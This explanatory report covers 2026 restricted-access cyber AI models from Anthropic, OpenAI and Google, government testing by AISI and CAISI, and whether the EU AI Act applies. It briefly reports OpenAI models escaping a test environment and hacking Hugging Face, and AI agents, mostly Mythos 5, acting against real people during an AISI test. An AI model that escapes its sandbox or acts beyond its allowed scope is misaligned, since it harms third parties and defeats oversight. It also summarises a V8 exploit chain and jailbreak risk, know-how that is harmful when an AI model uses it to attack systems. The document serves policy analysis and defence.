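# How governments respond to advanced AI models reserved for selected cyber defenders

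## Why some AI models are given only to selected cyber defenders

A restricted-access model is an AI model that its developer supplies to selected organisations but not to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, restricted access to a new model because it was good at breaking into computer systems. About fifty organisations that build or defend widely used software received it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google now run similar programmes. All three companies justify these programmes by saying they give defenders a head start, which is time to repair flaws before attackers can use a comparable model to find them.

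### What attackers and defenders have in common

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or method that turns the flaw into a working attack. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. A patch is the corrected code, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed.

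In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers used a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. Programs use whole numbers to pick items from lists in memory. If the number is far too large and V8 also skips the usual check on the list's length, an attacker can read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else, and perhaps run code there. V8 confines that code to a walled-off area, but the model found a second flaw that let the code out. OpenAI reported the findings privately to Google, which repaired the browser.

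An attacker would have done exactly the same work up to the moment of that private report, so a developer cannot just train a model to help defenders and refuse everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may own the code and plan to fix it, or may want to break into a system that runs it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the developer has to learn something about the person. Filters that look only at the request block defenders too, and by August many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

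### Project Glasswing at its launch

Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing a model named Claude Mythos, and shares of cybersecurity firms fell on the news, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

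Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its staff had used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By its account, one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. The programmer Willison highlighted another case from Anthropic's technical post, a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities together.

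Anthropic made these claims about its own product, but there is outside evidence for some of them. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had patched those flaws by launch day. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the text. Once Anthropic releases the full description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the description in April. The hash does not show how serious the flaw was or whether a weaker model would also have found it.

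Anthropic named eleven outside partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security bodies, since volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

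Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own foundational systems and fix them. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing their source code, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any repairs it could disclose. The named partners included no government agency, though Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

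### One model under two names

Anthropic said at launch that it hoped eventually to offer models of this strength widely, once it had safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) good enough to stop their misuse. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not yet have such safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough.

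Anthropic changed its mind within a week, but its two statements are roughly compatible because it gave up precision. The earlier post asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable 5's are deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests, and said they are triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions.

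Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version released the same day to Glasswing members, is the same underlying model as the public product, but with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the November versions, with the price lowered to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

This matters to governments in two ways. First, anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak (a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) can get much of what the restricted version offers from the public one. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Second, a government order against "the model" will affect a mass-market product as well as a security tool.

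Since August, business customers have also been able to use Mythos 5 indirectly, by having it scan their own code inside a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of findings with suggested patches. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch has far less to work with. The argument is sound about steering, but a list of flaws in a program is also useful to an attacker, so the product's safety depends heavily on the rule that customers scan only code they own.

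### How OpenAI and Google decide

OpenAI began earlier, with a public model. On 5 February 2026 it launched a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which users who verified their identity met fewer refusals. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, it announced that it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) commits the company to clear criteria and automated identity checks, because OpenAI does not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

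OpenAI also kept its most permissive model for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, so in practice its approach was closer to Glasswing's than its apparent rebuke suggested.

In August OpenAI reorganised this access, by then called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters around general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained in attack techniques. OpenAI tested both levels on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its ordinary filters and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent under Red. Blue made almost no difference because the refusals come from the model's training as well as from the filters around it. The test does not show how well Blue works for everyday defence, its intended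 use.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first for a small group of approved Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. The company added identity checks and more monitoring, and trained the model to stay within the systems a customer names. It had reason to add these safeguards, because earlier in the year OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a large online collection of AI models and code (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*).

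Google was the last to launch, on 2 September, with the Fairwind Program, which focused on keeping costs low. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the company's security chief, Flynn (2026), presented a small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, working inside CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and then writes and checks the repairs. More than 650 partners had joined by launch. By November Google was also offering vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, so the programmes have become more alike in this respect too.

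The table gives the terms as of late November and early December 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), OpenAI's Daybreak help page, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Anthropic's program has three levels and absorbed Glasswing in October.

| Programme and level | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Monitoring and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of suspected flaws, on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Identity check; Anthropic retains data to detect misuse, with some exemptions |
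| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | As above, plus staff background checks and company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review involving the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; the most severe techniques | As for Red Team Access, plus malware protection on managed devices |
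| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Identity and trust checks; monitoring of use; no automatic right to zero data retention |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals only by exception | Fewer refusals on newer models too, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber also requires a verified security setup and approved network addresses |
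| Google: Fairwind | Google Cloud customers, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and core technology firms | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender; for some, Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Background check on the organisation, which must itself track employees' use |

When a developer keeps a defender's prompts for monitoring, it also gets information about the defender's weak points. Some Daybreak Blue users were angry in the autumn when OpenAI told them it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even where they had opted out. OpenAI then explained that they could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic plans a system that would let large customers store the records themselves, but had not made it generally available by early December.

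### What governments want from such a release

Governments want to know what an advanced model can do, preferably before anyone outside the company uses it. On 2 June, hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models up to 30 days before public release, according to CyberScoop editor Otto.

Governments also want to use the model to defend their own networks. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But public bodies are not guaranteed access. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a "more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence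 or police customers, because such customers might use the capability for other purposes.

A government's most obvious aim is to prevent misuse of the model, whether through theft, resale or a customer who turns out to be dishonest. It also wants access to be distributed fairly, since a hospital outside the programme faces the same attackers as a bank inside it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes companies that now help decide which defenders get the best tools, a power that nobody in particular held before. Finally, a government wants software to be repaired, which takes more than finding flaws. By June, Anthropic was already calling the checking, reporting and patching of flaws the bottleneck.

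No single decision serves all five aims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that on 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone. A measure to control who could use the models therefore took them away from American defenders who were using them to get software repaired, and each day of the pause shortened the defenders' head start.

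### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview.
- **14 April:** OpenAI widens Trusted Access for Cyber and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- **2 June:** Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing; the US executive order on AI security follows within hours.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members.
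- **12 June:** The White House bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- **22 June:** OpenAI expands Daybreak and releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- **Between mid-June and August:** Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.
- **Early August:** OpenAI delays its Astra model after safety tests find critical hacking ability.
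- **10 August:** OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue and Red and introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **21 August:** Anthropic puts Mythos 5 into Claude Security and announces $35 million in credits for open-source security.
- **2 September:** Google launches the Fairwind Program.
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens its three access levels and begins moving Glasswing members to the highest.
- **5 November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Daybreak Red customers.
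- **By late November:** Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.
- **15 December:** Anthropic's deadline for Defense Access customers to adopt phishing-resistant logins and give up long-lived access keys.

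## Finding out what a restricted model can do

Any researcher can pay for access to an ordinary commercial model and start testing it the day it comes out. That was not possible with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The public had to rely on Anthropic's claims, a few patched bugs, and whatever the company's chosen partners chose to report. A government is in the same position unless the developer gives government testers access. Two public bodies have had such access: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

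### How testers get the model

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, was still called the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, when it announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the memoranda as not legally binding.

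On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. In return, the companies get findings they can use to improve their products and one main point of contact in the US government. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit the Trump administration's AI policy.

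Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, so outsiders cannot learn from them how much notice a company must give before a release, how long CAISI may work on a model, whether a company can refuse a particular test, or who decides what CAISI may publish. CAISI also did not name the models behind its figure of 40, so a member of Congress who wants to know whether it examined a given model in time has to ask CAISI or the company.

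Britain has been more open about its terms, which are loose. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models for 36 months, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The government's memorandum with OpenAI, also voluntary, provides only that the two sides may develop a new programme for sharing technical information. The government also agreed with Anthropic to continue an existing research collaboration. In practice, AISI has had deeper access than these terms suggest. It can switch off the developers' cyber filters for its tests, and it received a newer version of Mythos Preview after it had finished testing the first.

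The DeepMind memorandum also covers joint research and a possible version of Gemini for government departments, so AISI is testing the products of a company that its ministry works with. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective. William Isaac, DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not answer directly, but said that the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, that the researchers would publish their results, and that neither side would pay the other.

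The main worry is probably access rather than money. A company that dislikes a finding can be slower to share its next model, and a voluntary memorandum gives AISI no remedy. Still, AISI has published findings that embarrass its partners. Its *Incident Report*, from August, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own tests, and attributed nearly all of those actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The episode also embarrassed AISI, which paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

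### What a cyber evaluation involves

Evaluators first have to decide which version of the model to test, with which safeguards and tools, and how many tokens it can use. A model tested with its safeguards off will do things that the public version would refuse, so the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from it. Testing without safeguards is often right for a restricted release, because vetted customers receive a model with many of its safeguards lifted. A model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a larger one, so evaluators can report failure only at the budget they tested.

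The simplest tests are isolated challenges, known in security as capture-the-flag exercises. Each is a small target system containing a hidden piece of data, the flag, which the model can reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness. Evaluators can run hundreds of these and compare models across years. AISI sorts its challenges into levels from non-expert to expert.

AISI also uses a set of such tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model would complete 80 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI calculates this from the model's success rates and an estimate of how long a human expert would need for each task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI calculated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate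 is uncertain because AISI had timed real experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and just six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can show that it is very capable but can't measure how capable.

In an exploit-writing test, the model has to turn a flaw that somebody has already found into a working attack. ExploitBench, used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is one such test. Publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, so a model that writes exploits quickly leaves defenders less time to install the patch. A high score does not show that the model could have found the flaw, or that an attacker could get enough access to a real system to use the exploit.

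Neither kind of test requires the model to sustain a long operation. To test that, evaluators build a simulated network, called a cyber range, in which the model has to move between machines, choose its next step and recover from failures. AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

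The Last Ones is an easier target than most companies would be. The model starts with access to the network, the designers planted a route for it to find, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended networks, and 0 to 55 per cent once AI defenders joined in. In one scenario the defender kept the attacker off all 15 machines. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which covers an open set of ranges, found that attacking models varied a great deal from one run to the next, lost their way in long operations and left warning signals when defences were active. So a success on an undefended range can badly overstate the threat to a network that somebody is watching. Both papers predate the autumn's models, however, and a success rate of up to 55 per cent against an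 active defender is still worrying.

### AISI's results for Mythos Preview

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level isolated challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

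At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. This uncertainty matters less than it would in a drug trial, because an attacker needs only one success and can try again. At Anthropic's launch prices, a run that used all 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before discounts, which a criminal group could afford. On a monitored network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

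The model failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached that equipment, so its failure is no evidence that industrial systems were safe from it.

By May this result was out of date. AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The newer version had the same name and was still not on general sale. A government that tests a model once, before a restricted release, has tested only that version, so any agreement on access ought to cover later versions too.

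AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### The models of autumn 2026

GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and in July NIST reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had solved it in one of ten. AISI needed a harder range, so it built Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route.

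AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, broke into the simulated company in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

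AISI also reported that the two Astra models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. This evidence matters alongside the success rate because a model that only repeats known techniques mainly threatens organisations that have neglected known problems.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several limits to the result. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Because of a configuration mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without any login details, so in effect they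 began as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI still regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety document on 17 November, and AISI's findings became public two weeks later. Four days were enough to produce a clear answer because the model succeeded in every run. If it had succeeded in half its runs, AISI would have needed much more time to find out why.

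AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. It finds the two about equal on three other new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its developer can't control who tests it, and attackers can now get roughly the capabilities that Anthropic was restricting in the summer.

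### Whose evidence to rely on

Developers' own documents come first, usually contain the most detail, and can commit the company to a public standard. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can produce working zero-day exploits in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, would reach this level. OpenAI's threshold is public, unlike the classified one in the US executive order of June, so AISI could compare its own results with it. AISI concluded that Zero Energy supported the "Critical" rating. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold and chose the tests it ran.

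A government tester has no product to sell, can work with classified information and gets models with the safeguards off, but it depends on the developer's consent. Private testers, who also depend on developers when a model is not on sale, can add different kinds of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium and 39 per cent of the hard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for an AI. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite", which is a useful corrective to Zero Energy's perfect scores.

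Glasswing's partners can report how the model performs on software in everyday use, which no laboratory test covers. Anthropic said that the partners had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, but most were still undisclosed, so outsiders could not check the count. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) instead used the public record of disclosed flaws. It found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The increase was about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month.

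This is good evidence that something changed, and it does not rely on Anthropic's figures. It is weaker evidence of the model's own effect. Anthropic picked the firms, subsidised their use of the model and asked them to look for flaws, so some of the increase may come from effort that would also have found flaws with a weaker model. Mosk also notes that the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, though he found no sign that their behaviour changed at the launch.

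If a government can have only one of these, it should choose its own test, with the model's safeguards off, on a network that someone is defending. AISI has said since April that it intends to build defended ranges. Zero Energy is difficult, but it is not yet defended.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Anthropic stood to gain from alarm about Mythos Preview, because a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company and the models it does sell. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. One of the sceptics' better points was that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general release, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Suspicion about AI companies' motives has persisted. When AI agents misbehaved during tests in the summer, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, according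 to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Anthropic is very unlikely to have faked Mythos Preview's capabilities. AISI ran the model itself and saw it take over a simulated network, and the partners' disclosures rose in a public record that Anthropic does not control. These results do not confirm every number in Anthropic's announcement.

The sceptics have a stronger case on whether the model was far ahead of its rivals. In the spring, Anthropic had a clear lead in writing exploits, but its lead in running a whole attack was doubtful. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures that Mosk takes from CAISI and OpenAI. On The Last Ones, which tests whole attacks, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a difference that could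 be luck. AISI's isolated tasks cannot settle the question because both models scored close to full marks.

The alarm may still have been justified. If GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic may have been too cautious, OpenAI may not have been cautious enough, or OpenAI's public safeguards may have achieved what Anthropic achieved by restricting access. Running a benchmark on the underlying model cannot show which explanation is right.

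Developers can also have a reason to understate what their models can do. A company that wants to sell a model widely has an interest in testers not finding it dangerous. Under a voluntary agreement, it could give them an early version, or the final version only a few days before release. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed on Cooling Tower, but within weeks AISI had a newer version that could solve it. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead AISI with the first version.

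## Checking whether existing AI laws apply to a model not offered to the public

A government's power over a model comes from law, not from test results. Many duties in AI law begin only when a developer releases a model. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 imposed duties on frontier developers before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

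The AI Act and SB 53 can still apply to a model withheld from the public, because supplying it to a single outside company can count as a release. Both laws do less to regulate models that only their developer uses. The AI Act also does little to regulate a model supplied only to American companies.

### What counts as release in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model as having it. Models like Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly qualify.

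The rules apply to any provider, European or foreign, that places such a model on the Union market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the two definitions on which most cases depend. "Placing on the market" means making the model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition mentions the public or sets a minimum number of customers.

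The Commission published guidelines on these terms in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a programming interface or a cloud service, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The last example usually involves a private deal with one customer.

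Once a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk is on the market, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. The provider must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Models first placed on the market after 2 August 2025 had to meet these duties from the first day, so none of the restricted-access models of 2026 gets the two-year grace period given to older models.

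### One European partner, American partners only, or no partners

If a developer gives a restricted-access model to one bank in Frankfurt, which uses it to find flaws in its own software, the developer has supplied the model for use on the EU market. If the developer does this as part of its business, the full set of duties applies, even if the bank uses free credits.

The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development, treating Glasswing as activity before release. This argument is weak for a partner in the EU. The exclusion covers only activity before a provider places the model on the market, so it can't determine whether supplying a partner counts as placing it on the market. The bank is also using the model as a product to repair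 its systems, not helping to develop it, and Anthropic published a price for it. An outside laboratory that received the model only to evaluate it would have a much better claim to the exclusion.

The Act's national security exclusion covers only AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system is roughly a model plus the software that lets people use it, and the exclusion does not mention general-purpose models. A defence ministry's hacking tool built on Mythos could therefore fall outside the Act, but Anthropic would still have to meet its duties for the underlying model if it also supplied that model to banks.

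The EU's rules probably apply to Mythos 5 if Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, because both products are the same model under different names. The guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its development, sale and use, unless another company significantly modifies it. Selling Fable 5 in the EU would therefore put the underlying model on the Union market, and Anthropic would also have to deal with the risks of the version without cyber safeguards. This is a reading of the guidelines and not a ruling, but it would be odd if a provider could avoid its duties by removing the safeguards and changing the name.

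The answer is different if all the partners are American, as all eleven named partners were when Glasswing began. The Act's test is whether a model is placed on the Union market, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's final guidelines tie every example of release to that market, which the draft did not do consistently. So a model that stays with American companies in America is not on the market in the legal sense.

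The EU's AI Act could still apply in some cases. If an American partner builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the guidelines generally treat the original developer as the model's provider, unless the developer clearly ruled out such use. Many of the Glasswing partners employ engineers in Europe. If a partner lets those engineers use the model, the Commission could argue that the developer has supplied it for use in the Union, although the guidelines' examples do not settle the point.

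The Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use an AI system's output. A patch written by Mythos seems to count as such output if it runs on a German computer. CMS finds it unclear whether the clause also applies when a developer blocks its model in the EU but someone uses it to hack European systems. Even if the clause applies in both cases, it covers AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties still depend on placing a model on the market.

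The Commission took a broader view in April. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was a duty to reduce risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). He was referring to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic had committed to follow and which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Because the code is voluntary, it gives the Commission a good reason to question Anthropic but not clear legal authority over a model that nobody in Europe can use.

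According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that its developer shares with nobody can still be on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the European Union. A company that used an unreleased model to screen its European customers' requests would probably meet this test. It probably would not if its researchers used the model only to write code for the next one.

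Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues for much wider coverage. In practice, a developer's staff use a model inside an AI system, with tools and permissions. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Apollo therefore thinks internal use triggers the Act unless the developer built and uses the model only for scientific research. It thinks this exception does not cover research aimed at improving a product.

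Apollo argues persuasively that the scientific exception is narrow. However, a developer's own use of a model counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union". Apollo's argument could therefore apply to a developer whose staff in Dublin or Paris use the model, but it is much weaker if the staff are all in San Francisco and no output reaches Europe. The same recital also states that the definition should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers internal use in European offices, and it probably does not cover a laboratory that works entirely abroad.

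### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the summer's amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

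*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can now demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that runs it, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the Commission's testers do. These powers go far beyond the terms of AISI's voluntary memoranda, and a provider can't simply decline.

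In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. There must appear to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. In ordinary proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine.

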